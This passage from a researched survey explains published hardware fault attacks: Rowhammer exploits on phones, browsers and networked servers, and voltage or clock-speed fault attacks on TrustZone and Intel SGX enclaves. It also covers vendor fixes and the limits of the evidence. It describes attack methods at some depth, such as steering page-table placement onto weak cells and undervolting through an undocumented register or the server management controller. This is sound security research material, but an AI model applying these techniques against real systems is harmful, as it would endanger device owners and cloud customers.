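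The app can place a page table on a vulnerable cell because Linux always allocates memory from the smallest free block that is large enough, and splits a larger one only if it has to. The app takes all the large blocks, hammers them to find a useful cell, and then takes all the medium-sized blocks. It releases the large block containing that cell and immediately requests medium-sized blocks, which Linux can now provide only by splitting the released block. Finally, the app releases the medium-sized piece containing the cell and requests page tables until the smaller gaps elsewhere are full. Linux then has to put the next page table in the released piece.

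The app also chooses which page the entry with the vulnerable cell points to. Suppose the page table is in page 389 and the flip will clear a bit worth 8. The app makes the entry point to page 397, so that after the flip it points to page 389, the page table itself, which the app can then edit. The app uses this access to search the phone's memory for the record of its own rights and changes them to those of an administrator.

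The method can still fail if the bit does not flip again, but it avoids the web attack's one-in-nine gamble and is much less likely to crash the phone. About 6% of the flips were suitable. Even the vulnerable phone with the fewest flips had 30 suitable ones out of 429.

van der Veen and colleagues found flips on 18 of 27 phones: 17 of 21 with 32-bit processors and one of six with 64-bit processors. Even phones of the same model differed greatly. Of 15 Nexus 5 phones, three showed no flips and one showed 747,013. Heavy use in earlier research may have worn out some of these phones, so the share of vulnerable phones among ordinary users could be lower. The researchers estimated that a full attack would take between less than 30 seconds and slightly more than 15 minutes, depending on the phone. They confirmed this with a complete attack on one Nexus 5, which took under 20 seconds.

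Google rated the flaw critical and released a patch in November 2016 that stopped apps from requesting contiguous memory through ION. VUSec explained on its project page that the patch made the attack harder but still possible. An app could first use up the scattered memory, and Linux would then go back to allocating neighbouring pages in a predictable order. The group wanted Android to limit how much of this memory each app could take, but expected that such a fundamental change would never reach existing phones.

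### Using the graphics chip from a phone's browser

A web page on a phone cannot call ION, and evicting data from the main processor's cache was still too slow to flip bits. Frigo and colleagues tried Gruss and colleagues' eviction patterns on a Nexus 5 and gave the program the physical addresses, but each access took 697 nanoseconds and no bits flipped. Frigo and colleagues' attack, GLitch, runs on the phone's graphics processor instead.

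Browsers let web pages use the graphics processor through WebGL, an interface for drawing 3D graphics. On a phone, this processor shares main memory with the rest of the system but has its own caches. The two caches in the tested chips held only 1 and 32 kilobytes and always discarded the oldest entry first, so nine well-chosen reads were enough to reach DRAM again. The time between hammering reads fell to about 180 nanoseconds, well under the limit of roughly 260 nanoseconds that the researchers took from the earlier work on phones.

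The script also has to find neighbouring rows without huge pages. It reads a series of pages through the graphics processor and times the reads. If the pages lie next to each other in physical memory, most reads hit a row that is already open and finish sooner. By repeating this across its memory, the script finds continuous stretches long enough to hammer from both sides.

GLitch flips bits in JavaScript arrays rather than in page tables. Firefox stored each element of an array in 64 bits, and the first bits showed whether the element was a number or the address of an object. Flipping one of those first bits turns an address into a number, which the script can read to learn where its data is. A flip in the other direction turns a number that the script has chosen into an address. With both flips, the script can read and write any of the browser's memory and so run its own code there.

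Frigo and colleagues ran GLitch 17 times on a Nexus 5. It took over the browser in 15 runs, in 116 seconds on average, with times ranging from 47 seconds to nearly ten minutes. The other two runs failed without causing a crash. GLitch gives the attacker control of only the browser, whereas Drammer gives administrator rights over the whole phone. But GLitch only requires the victim to open the attacker's web page or a page showing the attacker's advertisement.

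The researchers flipped bits on three phone models, each about four years old, with closely related chips. They would have had to work out how the caches of other graphics processors behave before attacking those. The complete attack worked only in Firefox, but according to VUSec's *GLitch* page, bits also flipped in Chrome, where the researchers had done most of their experiments.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, said that WebGL gave the attacker precise timers and fast access to memory. Browser makers dealt only with the timers. Chrome and Firefox disabled the most precise timer. Chrome also made another source of timing less exact, and Firefox planned to do the same. These changes made it harder for an attacker to find contiguous memory, but VUSec knew of no proposed way to block the bit flips.

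Researchers had earlier modified Firefox to deny scripts a precise clock, but Frigo and colleagues were still able to build one using WebGL in both of the modified versions they tested. They concluded that the designers of such defences had implicitly assumed that an attacker could use only the main processor.

### Web pages against newer memory

Most later DDR4 chips contain Target Row Refresh (TRR), which refreshes rows next to heavily used ones and stops simple double-sided hammering. Native programs could still cause flips in some of these chips by hammering many rows at once, but this is much harder in JavaScript because the script has to evict each of those rows from the cache.

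In *SMASH* (2021), Finn de Ridder, Pietro Frigo and colleagues solved this by choosing hammered addresses that push one another out of the cache, which wastes fewer reads. They also found that the script has to keep in step with the memory's refresh commands, because TRR acts during them. The script does this by adding reads that the cache can answer. The attack took over Firefox in 15 minutes on average. It relied on huge pages, as the first JavaScript attack had, so turning them off would stop it in this form, with some loss of speed.

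*Posthammer*, by de Ridder, Patrick Jattke and Kaveh Razavi (2025), aimed to make browser attacks work on a wider range of DDR4 memory. A memory controller may postpone refresh commands while it is busy and send several together later. A script that provokes such delays can hammer for longer without interruption from ordinary refreshes or TRR.

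## 2018: Bit flips caused by network traffic alone

Until 2018, researchers assumed that a Rowhammer attacker had to run code on the victim's machine, as even attacks through a web page do. Hammering takes so many reads in such a short time that doing it from another computer seemed impossible. Two groups then showed independently that network traffic can be enough. In *Throwhammer*, Tatar, Konoth and colleagues (2018) used network cards that read a server's memory at a client's request. In *Nethammer*, Lipp, Gruss and colleagues (2018) relied on the memory accesses that a server's own software makes whenever a packet arrives.

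### Reading a server's memory through its network card

On an ordinary network, a server's network card writes incoming data to a buffer in memory and alerts the processor, which copies the data to the program that needs it. At high speeds, this copying takes up a lot of processor time. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids the copying. A program on the server registers part of its memory with the network card, and clients can then have the card read or write that memory without involving the processor. Databases and other data-centre software use RDMA for speed, and by 2018 Microsoft's Azure cloud offered virtual machines with it.

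An attacker using RDMA also doesn't need to evict data from the processor's cache, because the card's reads bypass it. A hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts the card to the registered pages, much as page tables restrict a program. Tatar and colleagues assumed that the server had this protection. But the IOMMU only controls which addresses the card can access, so it cannot stop charge from leaking out of cells in neighbouring rows.

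That left the question of speed. Suppose a bit flips after 300,000 reads from each of two rows within one refresh period of 64 milliseconds. If each read takes one packet, the client needs

(1000/64) × 300,000 × 2 = 9.375 million packets per second.

The researchers' network cards handled about 11 million packets per second at 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) and about 52 million at 40 Gbps. The slower setting is just fast enough to cause bit flips if the reads alternate perfectly between the two rows. In practice they did not, because several threads sent requests without coordinating, and some reads went to a row that was already open. The faster setting can tolerate many wasted reads because it delivers about 3.3 million packets per refresh period, nearly three times the number of row openings that Kim and colleagues achieved in their 2014 tests.

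### Flips at 40 and 10 Gbps

Tatar and colleagues connected two computers with Haswell processors and ran one half of their test program on each. The server half registered a large buffer, filled it with 1s or 0s and regularly checked it for changes. The client half repeatedly requested data from two addresses in the buffer. Linux had automatically moved the buffer to huge pages, which made double-sided hammering possible. Neither half needed special privileges.

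At 40 Gbps, the client flipped 464 different bits in a pair of Hynix memory modules within 30 minutes, and 185 in a pair from Corsair. At 10 Gbps, it flipped one bit in the Hynix modules, after 700.7 seconds. The researchers concluded that ordinary company and university networks are fast enough for the attack. A single flip is weak evidence for this, although they had not optimised their program and expected a better one to cause more flips.

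### Taking over a memcached server

The test program needed a helper on the server to find the flips, but a real attack does not. Tatar and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking a version of memcached that supports RDMA. Memcached is a program that many large websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. A client stores and retrieves each item using a name called a key.

The client fills the server's memory with 1-megabyte items whose contents it knows. Some of these end up next to the buffers that memcached has registered with the network card. The client hammers the buffers, then retrieves its items and looks for changed bits.

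Memcached links items whose keys belong in the same slot of its index, so each item contains the address of the next. Once the attacker has found a weak cell, they replace the large item there with smaller ones, sized so that one of these addresses falls on the cell. The client then hammers again. If the bit flips, the address points into the middle of another of the attacker's items, which already contains a fake item. Requests for the fake item can read and change other parts of the program's memory, which lets the attacker run code on the server. The attack does not depend on any bug in memcached.

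About 1.2% of the flips were in a suitable position. Finding one took 5.1 minutes in the Hynix modules and 19.2 minutes in the Corsair modules. On a 10 Gbps network, the search would take about 17 hours on average if a flip occurred every 700 seconds.

These figures assume that the client can delete the large item or have memcached reassign its memory, but the RDMA version of memcached did not yet support either. Without these functions, an attacker has to fill the memory with items of one size and hope that a flip hits the right place. With the most effective item size, 0.2% of flips from 0 to 1 gave the attacker control and 0.5% crashed the server.

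### Isolating the network buffers

Tatar and colleagues considered it unrealistic to switch off RDMA, so they tried to contain the flips. An RDMA client can hammer only the registered buffers. If unused rows surround these buffers, flips in those rows do no harm. The researchers wrote a memory allocator, ALIS, that arranges buffers this way without changes to the operating system.

It is difficult to find out which rows are neighbours because memory controllers spread consecutive addresses over different banks and modules to work faster. A page may cover parts of several rows, and a row may hold parts of several pages. ALIS reserves a block of memory and works out where each page lies using the controller's address formulas, which manufacturers or other researchers have published. It rules out any row it holds only in part. Among the remaining rows, it keeps those at the edges of each continuous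 stretch as guards and gives the program the rows in between. It then returns the memory it does not need.

When the researchers hammered buffers that ALIS had allocated, they found no flips outside those buffers. Memcached ran about as fast as before, and HERD, another data store that uses RDMA, handled 0.4% fewer requests per second. But ALIS guarantees only one guard row on each side, and as Lipp and colleagues pointed out, the 2014 tests had found some flips eight or more rows away. ALIS also doesn't protect against hammering outside the registered buffers. Tatar and colleagues suspected that a network attack might work without RDMA, and Nethammer is such an attack.

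### Hammering without RDMA

In Nethammer, the attacker floods the server with very small packets, for example empty ones sent with UDP, a simple internet protocol. For each packet, the operating system runs the same code and reads the same addresses. The cache normally answers almost all of these reads, so the attack works only if something on the server makes them go to DRAM. Lipp and colleagues identified three ways in which this can happen:

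- The software that handles packets uses uncached memory, which is common on ARM devices.
- The software executes a flush instruction.
- The server restricts how much of the cache the software can use. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) lets cloud providers do this so that one customer's virtual machine cannot slow down the others by filling the cache. If the share is very small, the software soon evicts its own data.

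The attacker does not choose which addresses the server reads, so the reads might not reach two rows in the same bank. In the 2014 experiments, reading a single address flipped no bits because the row stayed open. But many newer memory controllers close a row early when the next read will probably go to a different one. Repeated reads from one address then keep reopening its row, which can flip bits nearby.

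Lipp and colleagues calculated that a connection of 500 megabits per second can carry 1,024,000 of the smallest packets per second. On some versions of Linux, one function runs six times for each packet, which gives

1,024,000 × 6 × 0.064 ≈ 393,000

accesses per refresh period. This is well above the 139,000 openings that flipped a bit in one module in the 2014 tests. Most of the functions ran only once per packet, however, which gives about 65,500 accesses. That would not have been enough for the same module, but it exceeds the total of 43,000 that flipped bits in one laptop in the 2015 tests.

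The researchers tested three computers with DDR4 memory and an older phone, a Nexus 4. They flooded the computers from two other machines through a gigabit switch.

| Condition on the target | Target | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| Network driver with a flush instruction | Desktop | One every 350 ms |
| Smallest possible cache share | First server | 45 per hour |
| Smallest possible cache share, rows closed at once | Second server | 11 in 4 hours |
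| Smallest possible cache share, rows left open | Second server | None in 4 hours, 46 in a longer run of 10 hours |
| One uncached access per packet | First server | Some, number not given |
| Uncached memory in general use | Phone | None in 12 hours |

The phone's network adapter carried less than 16 megabits per second, which the researchers considered far too slow.

The desktop produced by far the most flips, but its configuration was the least realistic. It ran a non-standard network driver. For their revised 2020 paper, Lipp and colleagues searched open-source code and found only one network driver with a flush instruction, which was outdated. They also suggested that an attacker could avoid detection by sending traffic in bursts of a few hundred milliseconds. This is plausible if a flip takes 350 milliseconds, but on the second server the first flip came after 90 minutes of continuous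 traffic. A busy server may be easier to attack, since the same machine had 27 flips in 15 minutes when its processor was under 35% load.

### What the flips did

An attacker using Nethammer cannot choose which bits flip. In the tests, flips crashed programs and froze machines. One computer would no longer start, probably because a flip had changed the record of where a file was stored, causing a program to overwrite part of the operating system on disk. Damage to data on disk remains after a restart.

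Lipp and colleagues also described how an attacker can make a useful flip more likely by making the server load large amounts of valuable data. If RSA public keys fill 80% of the memory, a random flip has about an 80% chance of hitting the number N in one of them. The attacker can then try to factor the altered number, as in *Flip Feng Shui*. Another target is a server that tells browsers which security certificates have been revoked. In one common program, a single flip can change the letter R, for revoked, to V, for valid. If each entry is about 100 bytes long, about one bit in 800 will make this change when flipped.

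The 2020 version of *Nethammer* reports that flips occurred in such applications, though less often than flips that caused crashes. It gives no success rate for a complete attack of this kind. The evidence that Nethammer can disable a server is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can take one over.

### The claim about earlier defences

In 2018, Lipp and colleagues called their attack, Nethammer, "a security landslide" and claimed to have invalidated all Rowhammer defences that assume a local attacker. None of the defence papers they had reviewed mentioned even the theoretical possibility of an attack without local code. In 2020, they claimed more cautiously to have invalidated the threat models of such defences, and said most of the leading ones did not affect Nethammer.

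The claim is convincing for defences that look for a hammering program and stop it, because in Nethammer the operating system itself does the hammering, and nobody can simply shut it down. The claim does not apply to defences such as PARA, whose random refreshes work regardless of what caused the reads. Lipp and colleagues thought that error-correcting memory or a larger cache share would probably stop the version of their attack that relies on CAT.

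They also concluded that TRR does not prevent Rowhammer, but their own results are more mixed. When they hammered the same memory locally on a server where TRR appeared to be active, bits still flipped in rows further away but no longer in directly neighbouring ones.

### How far the attacks reach

Both attacks use only network traffic, but they require different access. A Throwhammer attacker has to be a client of a service that uses RDMA. A Nethammer attacker only needs to be able to send packets to the server, but the attack works only if the server's operator has configured it in a way that makes the attack possible. In both experiments, the attacking machines were on the same fast local network as the target. Neither group reported a test over the internet.

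Both attacks also need vulnerable memory. Tatar and colleagues used DDR3 modules that already showed flips in a public Rowhammer test. Lipp and colleagues assumed memory without error correction (ECC), although many servers have ECC. At the hosting company Hetzner, 12.7% of the dedicated servers on sale combined an Intel Xeon server processor with memory that lacked ECC. ECC does not fully prevent Rowhammer attacks either. In *ECC.fail* (2025), Yarom, Genkin and colleagues demonstrated the first complete Rowhammer attack on Intel servers with DDR4 ECC memory.

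*Understanding Rowhammer Attacks through the Lens of a Unified Reference Framework* (2019) describes network Rowhammer as the only truly remote kind of Rowhammer attack, but describes remote attacks as more constrained and harder to carry out than local ones.

There seems to be no published replication of either network attack. In the closest later work, *Thunderhammer*, Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) caused flips with a device plugged into a computer's expansion slot or Thunderbolt port. Like a network card, such a device can read memory without running code on the processor, but the attacker has to plug it in. In their review of earlier attacks through peripherals, Throwhammer and Nethammer were still the only network attacks.

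Experiments by Dumitru and colleagues suggest that newer memory would be a serious obstacle. An off-the-shelf device that sent a read request about every 117 nanoseconds, roughly as fast as Throwhammer, flipped bits in DDR3. It failed on a machine with DDR4 memory and TRR, where the attacker has to hammer at least eight rows. Sending requests more than six times as fast did not help, because the memory controller examined up to 21 waiting requests and reordered them to open fewer rows. The researchers got flips there only with a custom design that timed the requests to within a few nanoseconds and paused briefly after each batch.

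A network attacker would struggle to achieve such precise timing because queues can delay packets. Nethammer did flip bits in DDR4, but Dumitru and colleagues report that it did so only in memory whose TRR failed to stop double-sided hammering. No one appears to have shown a network attack on DDR4 that requires hammering many rows.

There is also no known case of criminals using Rowhammer, whether over a network or locally. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 32 papers on attacks and reported no known use outside academia. It criticised the research for small samples and unrealistic scenarios, and called for more attempts to reproduce published results. Criminal use may have gone unnoticed, because a crash caused by hammering can look like an ordinary memory fault, and an altered public key returns to normal when the server next loads it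 from disk.

Local attacks work less often on ordinary computers than laboratory results suggest. For *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026), volunteers ran automated Rowhammer tests on 822 systems, and bits flipped on 93 (11.3%). The researchers thought this was enough to interest real attackers. However, the tests ran on the machines themselves, and the tools that worked on DDR4 needed 1-gigabyte pages, which an attacker without elevated privileges cannot normally use. The share of computers vulnerable to network traffic alone is probably much smaller.

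## 2017 to 2023: Faults caused through voltage and frequency controls

Rowhammer changes data in memory but does not disrupt the processor's calculations. From 2017, researchers also used software alone to make processors miscalculate, by raising the clock speed or lowering the supply voltage. Pay-television hackers had done much the same to smartcards in the 1990s with home-made readers. The new attacks use controls that manufacturers build into phones and computers to save energy.

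Only privileged software can use these controls, so the attacks matter mainly for technologies meant to keep secrets even from the administrator, such as ARM's TrustZone and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX lets a program run part of its code in an enclave.

### Why software controls voltage and clock speed

The power that a processor uses for its calculations is roughly proportional to its clock frequency f and to the square of its supply voltage V:

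P ∝ f × V²

Lowering both voltage and frequency by 20% cuts the power to 0.8³, or about half. A given task then takes 25% longer but uses 36% less energy. Phones and computers therefore adjust both values constantly, depending on how much work there is.

Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, were the first to examine this technique for security problems. They explained that hardware alone cannot manage it well, because the operating system has the best information about the workload. On the phone they studied, Google's Nexus 6, the operating system chooses among 15 approved combinations of frequency and voltage. A driver, a part of the operating system that controls a piece of hardware, then writes the chosen values to the clock and voltage control registers.

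### The timing condition

At each tick of the clock, tiny storage elements in the processor take in a new bit and pass it on. The signal then travels through other circuits to the next storage element, where it must arrive slightly before the following tick. The time for which it has to be stable before that tick is the setup time. Leaving out some smaller terms, the processor works correctly only if

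clock period > signal delay + setup time.

If the signal arrives too late, the next element keeps its old value, and the processor continues with a wrong bit.

An attacker can break this condition by raising the clock frequency, which shortens the period, or by lowering the voltage, which slows the signals but leaves the period unchanged. In one attack, Tang and colleagues raised the frequency from 2.61 to 3.69 GHz, which reduced the time between ticks from 0.38 to 0.27 nanoseconds. To see the effect of voltage, suppose a processor runs at 2 GHz, with ticks 0.5 nanoseconds apart, and its slowest signal needs 0.42 nanoseconds including the setup time. If a lower voltage lengthens that time by 25%, to 0.525 nanoseconds, the signal misses the tick.

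The two methods can also be combined, since a lower voltage reduces the frequency at which faults begin. A limit on frequency or voltage alone is therefore not enough, because values that are each acceptable may be unsafe together.

Manufacturers choose the approved combinations so that the condition always holds. But Tang and colleagues found nothing in the Nexus 6's hardware that enforced these combinations. A driver could set other values, and the phone froze or restarted if they were too extreme. Two later Google phones, the Nexus 6P and the Pixel, also accepted settings that made them unstable.

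### Two attacks on TrustZone

TrustZone divides a phone into a normal part, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure part for sensitive tasks such as storing keys. Android cannot read the secure part's memory, but both parts take turns on the same processor cores. A core's voltage and clock speed apply to whichever part is running, so the voltage and speed Android sets also affect the secure part's calculations.

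The attacker's code runs on the same chip and must keep running without faults. On the Nexus 6, all four cores share one voltage but each has its own clock. Tang and colleagues ran their attack code on one core and the secure code on another, and briefly raised only the second core's frequency.

Their first attack extracted a key for AES, the standard cipher that replaced DES. AES has ten rounds at the key length they used. If a fault changes a single byte at the start of the eighth round, differential fault analysis can reduce the number of possible keys from 2¹²⁸ to about 2¹², or roughly 4,000. Of the approximately 360 faults the researchers observed, more than 60% affected just one round, and over half of those changed only one byte. They needed 20 attempts on average to get a one-byte fault in the eighth round. A computer then took 12 minutes to produce a list of 3,650 possible keys that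 included the correct one.

The second attack made the phone accept an attacker-signed program for its secure part. Before loading one, the Nexus 6 checks a chain of RSA signatures. The checking code reverses the byte order of the public number N, and a fault at this point can change N in a predictable way, apparently by making the processor skip instructions. In one case, the bytes a7 77 51 1b became a7 77 77 77. As in *Flip Feng Shui*, the attacker needs an altered N that is easy to factor. The code derives another value from the correct N before the fault, so Tang and colleagues also had to adjust the signature to work with both that value and the altered N.

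The timing was much harder than in the AES attack. Reversing the bytes takes about 65,000 clock cycles, while checking the whole chain takes 1.08 billion. To find the right moment, the attack code tracked which of its own entries the secure code pushed out of the shared cache. In 6,000 attempts, the researchers changed N 1,153 times and obtained 805 different numbers, of which they could factor 38. They picked one of the 38 and produced it about once in every 65 attempts.

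The second attack is stronger evidence of a real danger because it targeted the phone's own signature check. For the first, Tang and colleagues had no access to a real AES program in TrustZone, so they wrote a textbook version and installed it through a known flaw in old firmware. They also used this flaw in the second attack, but only to read the altered N while tuning their settings.

Both attacks need a malicious driver in Android's kernel, the core of the operating system, so the attacker must first take over Android but does not need to touch the phone. Tang and colleagues stressed that they had exploited no hardware or software bug, since the controls worked as designed. The manufacturers they informed reproduced the fault within three weeks.

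In 2019, Qiu and colleagues published VoltJockey, an attack on TrustZone that changes the voltage instead of the clock speed. According to Murdock and colleagues, Qiu's group later used it to cause faults in a test version of AES on Intel processors with SGX.

### Lowering the voltage of an Intel processor

*V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) gave several reasons why such attacks had at first seemed unlikely to work on PCs. Intel's processors run at speeds from a fixed list that Intel has tested thoroughly. All cores share the same voltage and clock speed, so disturbing one core also disturbs the core that runs the attack. The processors also contain circuits that detect hardware errors and correct some of them.

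However, Intel had built in a way for software to change the voltage. Tuning programs, including Intel's own Extreme Tuning Utility, write to control register 0x150, which Intel did not document. Other people had already worked out its format by studying such programs. The register raises or lowers the normal voltage by a chosen amount, in steps of about one millivolt (mV). Only software with administrator or operating-system rights can write to it.

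Two groups independently used this register to attack enclaves. Murdock and colleagues reported their attack, Plundervolt, to Intel on 7 June 2019. Kenjar and colleagues developed V0LTpwn while the Plundervolt findings were still confidential.

Murdock and colleagues lowered the voltage just before the processor entered the enclave and restored it afterwards. They had to find a voltage low enough to cause errors in the enclave but high enough to keep the rest of the system running. Simple operations such as addition never failed in their tests, but multiplication did. They suspected that multiplication failed because its signals pass through more circuitry, which leaves less time to spare before the next clock tick.

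On one Core i3 processor running at 2 GHz, small changes in voltage made a large difference to how often a multiplication had to run before it gave a wrong result:

| Voltage reduction | Multiplications before a fault |
|---|---|
| 130 mV | 1 billion |
| 131 mV | 100 million |
| 132 mV | 10 million |
| 141 mV | 1 million |
| 146 mV | 500,000 |

When the researchers tried to get a fault within 100,000 multiplications, the processor crashed at a reduction of 161 mV.

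The right setting also varies with the individual chip and its temperature. One processor of this model remained stable down to about 250 mV below its normal voltage, while two others crashed at around 160 mV below. One chip needed a reduction of 250 mV at 47°C but 270 mV at 39°C. Murdock and colleagues needed reductions of between 100 and 260 mV across the processors they tested.

They caused faults in all nine processors with SGX they tried, from Skylake, Intel's 2015 design, onwards. The register had no apparent effect on the core voltage of an older Xeon server processor without SGX.

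### Why memory encryption did not stop the faults

SGX's designers assumed that an attacker might control all software outside the enclave, including the operating system. They also treated main memory as untrusted, so the processor encrypts an enclave's data before storing it in DRAM and checks it for changes when reading it back. If an attacker flips a bit in this data with Rowhammer, the check fails and the whole machine stops. The attacker can crash the computer but cannot make the enclave use the altered data, so enclaves seemed immune to fault attacks.

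Plundervolt causes the error inside the processor, before the result reaches memory. The processor then encrypts the wrong result, which passes the later integrity check because nothing has altered it since encryption.

Murdock and colleagues used such errors to extract an RSA key from an enclave running Intel's cryptographic library. At first they lowered the voltage by 225 mV for the whole calculation. This apparently damaged both halves of the signature, but the attack requires one half to be correct, so they restored the normal voltage after the first third of the calculation. A single faulty result was then enough to recover a 2048-bit key.

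The researchers also attacked AES. Intel's processors have instructions that carry out a whole AES round in hardware. Lowering the voltage by 195 mV on one processor and 232 mV on another flipped a single bit in the result of such an instruction. The researchers needed five attempts on average to get a fault in the eighth round, and extracted the full key in a couple of minutes.

### Wrong multiplications in bug-free code

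Software that uses no cryptography is also at risk, because programs constantly multiply numbers to work out where their data is. To find an entry in a list, a program computes

address = start of list + entry number × entry size.

The compiler, which translates the programmer's code into machine instructions, often adds such multiplications. If the result of one is wrong, the program reads or writes the wrong memory location even though its code has no bugs.

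Murdock and colleagues demonstrated this with an enclave that decides which other enclaves may run on a computer. It searches a list of approved developers in which each entry takes up 33 bytes, so entry 527,670 should be 17,413,110 bytes from the start. When the researchers lowered the voltage by 118 mV, the calculation produced a negative number, and the enclave looked about 519 million bytes before the list, in memory outside the enclave that the attacker controlled. The attacker could put a fake entry there, and the enclave would accept it as part of the list.

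A usable fault almost always occurred within 100 calls to the enclave, but the researchers wrote this enclave themselves, loosely following Intel's published example. The list needed about 530,000 entries because multiplications of smaller numbers rarely failed before the processor crashed. The enclave also revealed which entry it was checking, which a real attacker would have to find out by other means.

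Faults can also make a program reserve too little memory. In one test, a single flipped bit made 2,883,520 × 8 come out as 6,290,944 instead of 23,068,160. A program reserving memory for that many 8-byte items would get about a quarter of the space it needed, and would overwrite other data when it stored the remaining items. Murdock and colleagues showed this overflow in an enclave by writing the wrong number into the code, so they did not demonstrate the complete attack with a real voltage fault.

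Checking every multiplication would be laborious. Even a minimal enclave built with Intel's tools contained 23 multiplications in its supporting code, and the corresponding part of Microsoft's tools contained 203. Intel's version of the function that reserves memory already checked large multiplications by dividing the result. Its programmers added the check to catch results too big for the processor to store, but it also detects many voltage faults.

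### How reliable the faults were

Kenjar and colleagues studied how to make faults more frequent. They moved other programs away from the core that ran the enclave to minimize crashes. Intel's cores can run two programs at once, and the researchers used the second slot for a small program that kept the core busy and hot. With the voltage about 5 mV above the point where the system became unstable, bits flipped without triggering the processor's error detection.

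The results differed greatly between cores of the same chip. Kenjar and colleagues tested an enclave that used a version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, to compute codes that show whether a message has changed. On one core of a Core i7-8700K, about 96% of the calculations for short messages were wrong, while another core produced almost no errors. On an i7-7700K, the core that failed most often had an error rate of about 18%.

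In a separate test, up to 99% of runs caused an enclave to take a code path that should have been impossible. Each run repeated the vulnerable calculation 10,000 times, so the chance of success in a single calculation was probably much lower. Kenjar and colleagues did not extract a key in either test. Their work is better evidence that faults can be frequent, but Plundervolt shows more clearly what an attacker could gain from them.

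The abstract of *V0LTpwn* concludes that the old assumption that fault attacks require physical presence "may no longer be justified on x86", the processor family that most PCs and servers use.

Murdock and colleagues saw no security threat on Intel processors without SGX, because an attacker who can write to the voltage register already controls the system. A cloud customer could attack other customers from a rented virtual machine only if the provider gave that machine access to the register. The researchers found no real configuration that allowed this access.

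### Intel's fix

Intel fixed the flaw, CVE-2019-11157, with two updates. The first, to the BIOS (the software that starts the computer), turns off the voltage register's tuning function. The second, to the microcode (the processor's internal code), includes the state of this function in SGX's attestation.

Attestation lets someone far away check an enclave before trusting it with secrets. The processor produces a signed report about the enclave and the machine's security settings, and Intel's service verifies it. If voltage control is still on, the service now flags the machine as needing a configuration change, and the enclave's owner can refuse to send any secrets. The BIOS update alone would not be enough, because the administrator, who might be the attacker, could choose not to install it.

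*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) reports that two of three computers from different manufacturers still allowed software to lower the voltage with the latest BIOS installed.

Murdock and colleagues had recommended turning off the function but also considered milder options. The processor could return to its normal voltage whenever it enters an enclave, as an older Intel security technology did. But another core could then lower the shared voltage again, so the processor would have to keep checking, and each voltage change takes hundreds of thousands of clock cycles. Another option was to allow only safe reductions, but this would require testing every chip at every frequency, and the safe values may change as a chip ages.

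Turning off the function prevents users from lowering the voltage slightly, which they often do to save energy and reduce heat. Kenjar and colleagues cite measurements in which lowering the voltage this way improved energy efficiency by up to 20%.

The fix blocks one way of reaching the voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard that powers the processor. Murdock and colleagues warned that there might be others. They noted that the regulator apparently did not check where its commands came from, so someone with access to the motherboard might be able to send their own.

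### VoltPillager: The same attack with a $30 circuit board

Chen and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on Plundervolt, confirmed this suspicion. On modern Intel systems, the processor requests a voltage by sending short messages to the regulator along a few wires. The researchers worked out the message format and connected a small microcontroller board, which costs about $30 to build, to two of the wires. The board sends its own messages, and the regulator acts on them because they are not authenticated.

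The processor keeps sending its own requests, and it freezes if too many of them collide with the attacker's. The board therefore sends only short bursts. Software on the computer tells the board when to start, so the attacker needs control of the operating system as well as access to the motherboard.

The attack worked on a fully updated computer with the voltage register turned off. Chen and colleagues again extracted an RSA key from an enclave. They also attacked an unmodified Microsoft example enclave that encrypts files with AES. On one computer, they obtained a suitable fault in less than 15 seconds and then calculated the key in about two minutes.

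The board was also more precise than software. Murdock and colleagues needed more than 100,000 multiplications to get a fault, while Chen and colleagues needed as few as 1,680. When they ran one test 60 times with the same settings, 53 runs produced a fault, and three quarters of these faults came within 300 repetitions of the same point in the program.

Chen and colleagues also discovered a new kind of fault, in which a low voltage seems to briefly delay the writing of a value. In one example, a program sets a length to 7 and then reduces it to 4 if it is too large. The comparison apparently used the old value instead of 7, so the program did not reduce the length and wrote past the permitted part of a list. They first noticed such faults with the board, but demonstrated this example inside an enclave using software alone, on a laptop without Intel's fix.

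### Intel's reply and the untrusted cloud provider

The researchers informed Intel in March 2020. In May, Intel replied that opening the computer's case and tampering with the hardware was "out of scope for SGX threat model", and that it had not designed the Plundervolt fix to stop such attacks. It would therefore take no further action.

This explicit exclusion may be reasonable on a personal computer, but it causes more difficulty in the cloud, where the provider owns the servers and can open them at any time. According to Chen and colleagues, much academic work relied on SGX to protect enclaves even from a malicious provider. Fortanix, which makes software for SGX, told customers they could use a public cloud without trusting its operator with their data. Murdock and colleagues had also believed that SGX's threat model included attackers with physical access.

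If Intel's reading is correct, customers still have to trust the provider not to open the case. Attestation cannot protect them from this, because the voltage register is turned off and the machine's settings look safe.

Chen and colleagues thought there was no easy way to protect the connection to the regulator. Even if the regulator accepted only signed messages, a provider could replace it with one of its own or order motherboards with the attack built in. They suggested that future processors monitor their own supply voltage, as many smartcards do.

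### PMFault: Reaching the regulator through server management software

In its reply, Intel assumed that an attacker would have to open the case to reach the regulator. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that software could also reach it on some servers.

Servers usually contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators monitor and restart the server remotely even when the main processor has crashed. Server motherboards often have an additional connection for managing the power supply. On the Supermicro X11SSL-CF, a widely used model, this connected the BMC to the voltage regulator. Commands sent over this connection override the processor's own requests and do not use register 0x150, so Intel's fix has no effect on them.

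Chen and Oswald found three ways to send such commands:

- An attacker with administrator rights on the server can use a standard management command, which passes messages through the BMC to the regulator. This does not require the BMC's password.
- With the same rights, the attacker can install altered software on the BMC, which did not properly check where updates came from.
- An attacker who knows the BMC's password can install the altered software over the management network, without any rights on the main operating system.

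The researchers soldered wires to the motherboard while working out how it functioned, but the finished attack needs no physical access. They call it remote because an attacker can carry it out over an ordinary network login. Its access requirements make it mainly an attack by privileged software, like Plundervolt.

They tested it on a Xeon server processor with SGX, using an enclave that computed RSA signatures. In 253 tests over about nine hours, they caused faults in 194 and recovered the private key in 66 (26%), an average of one recovery in less than nine minutes. When a test crashed the server, an automatic system restarted it and continued testing.

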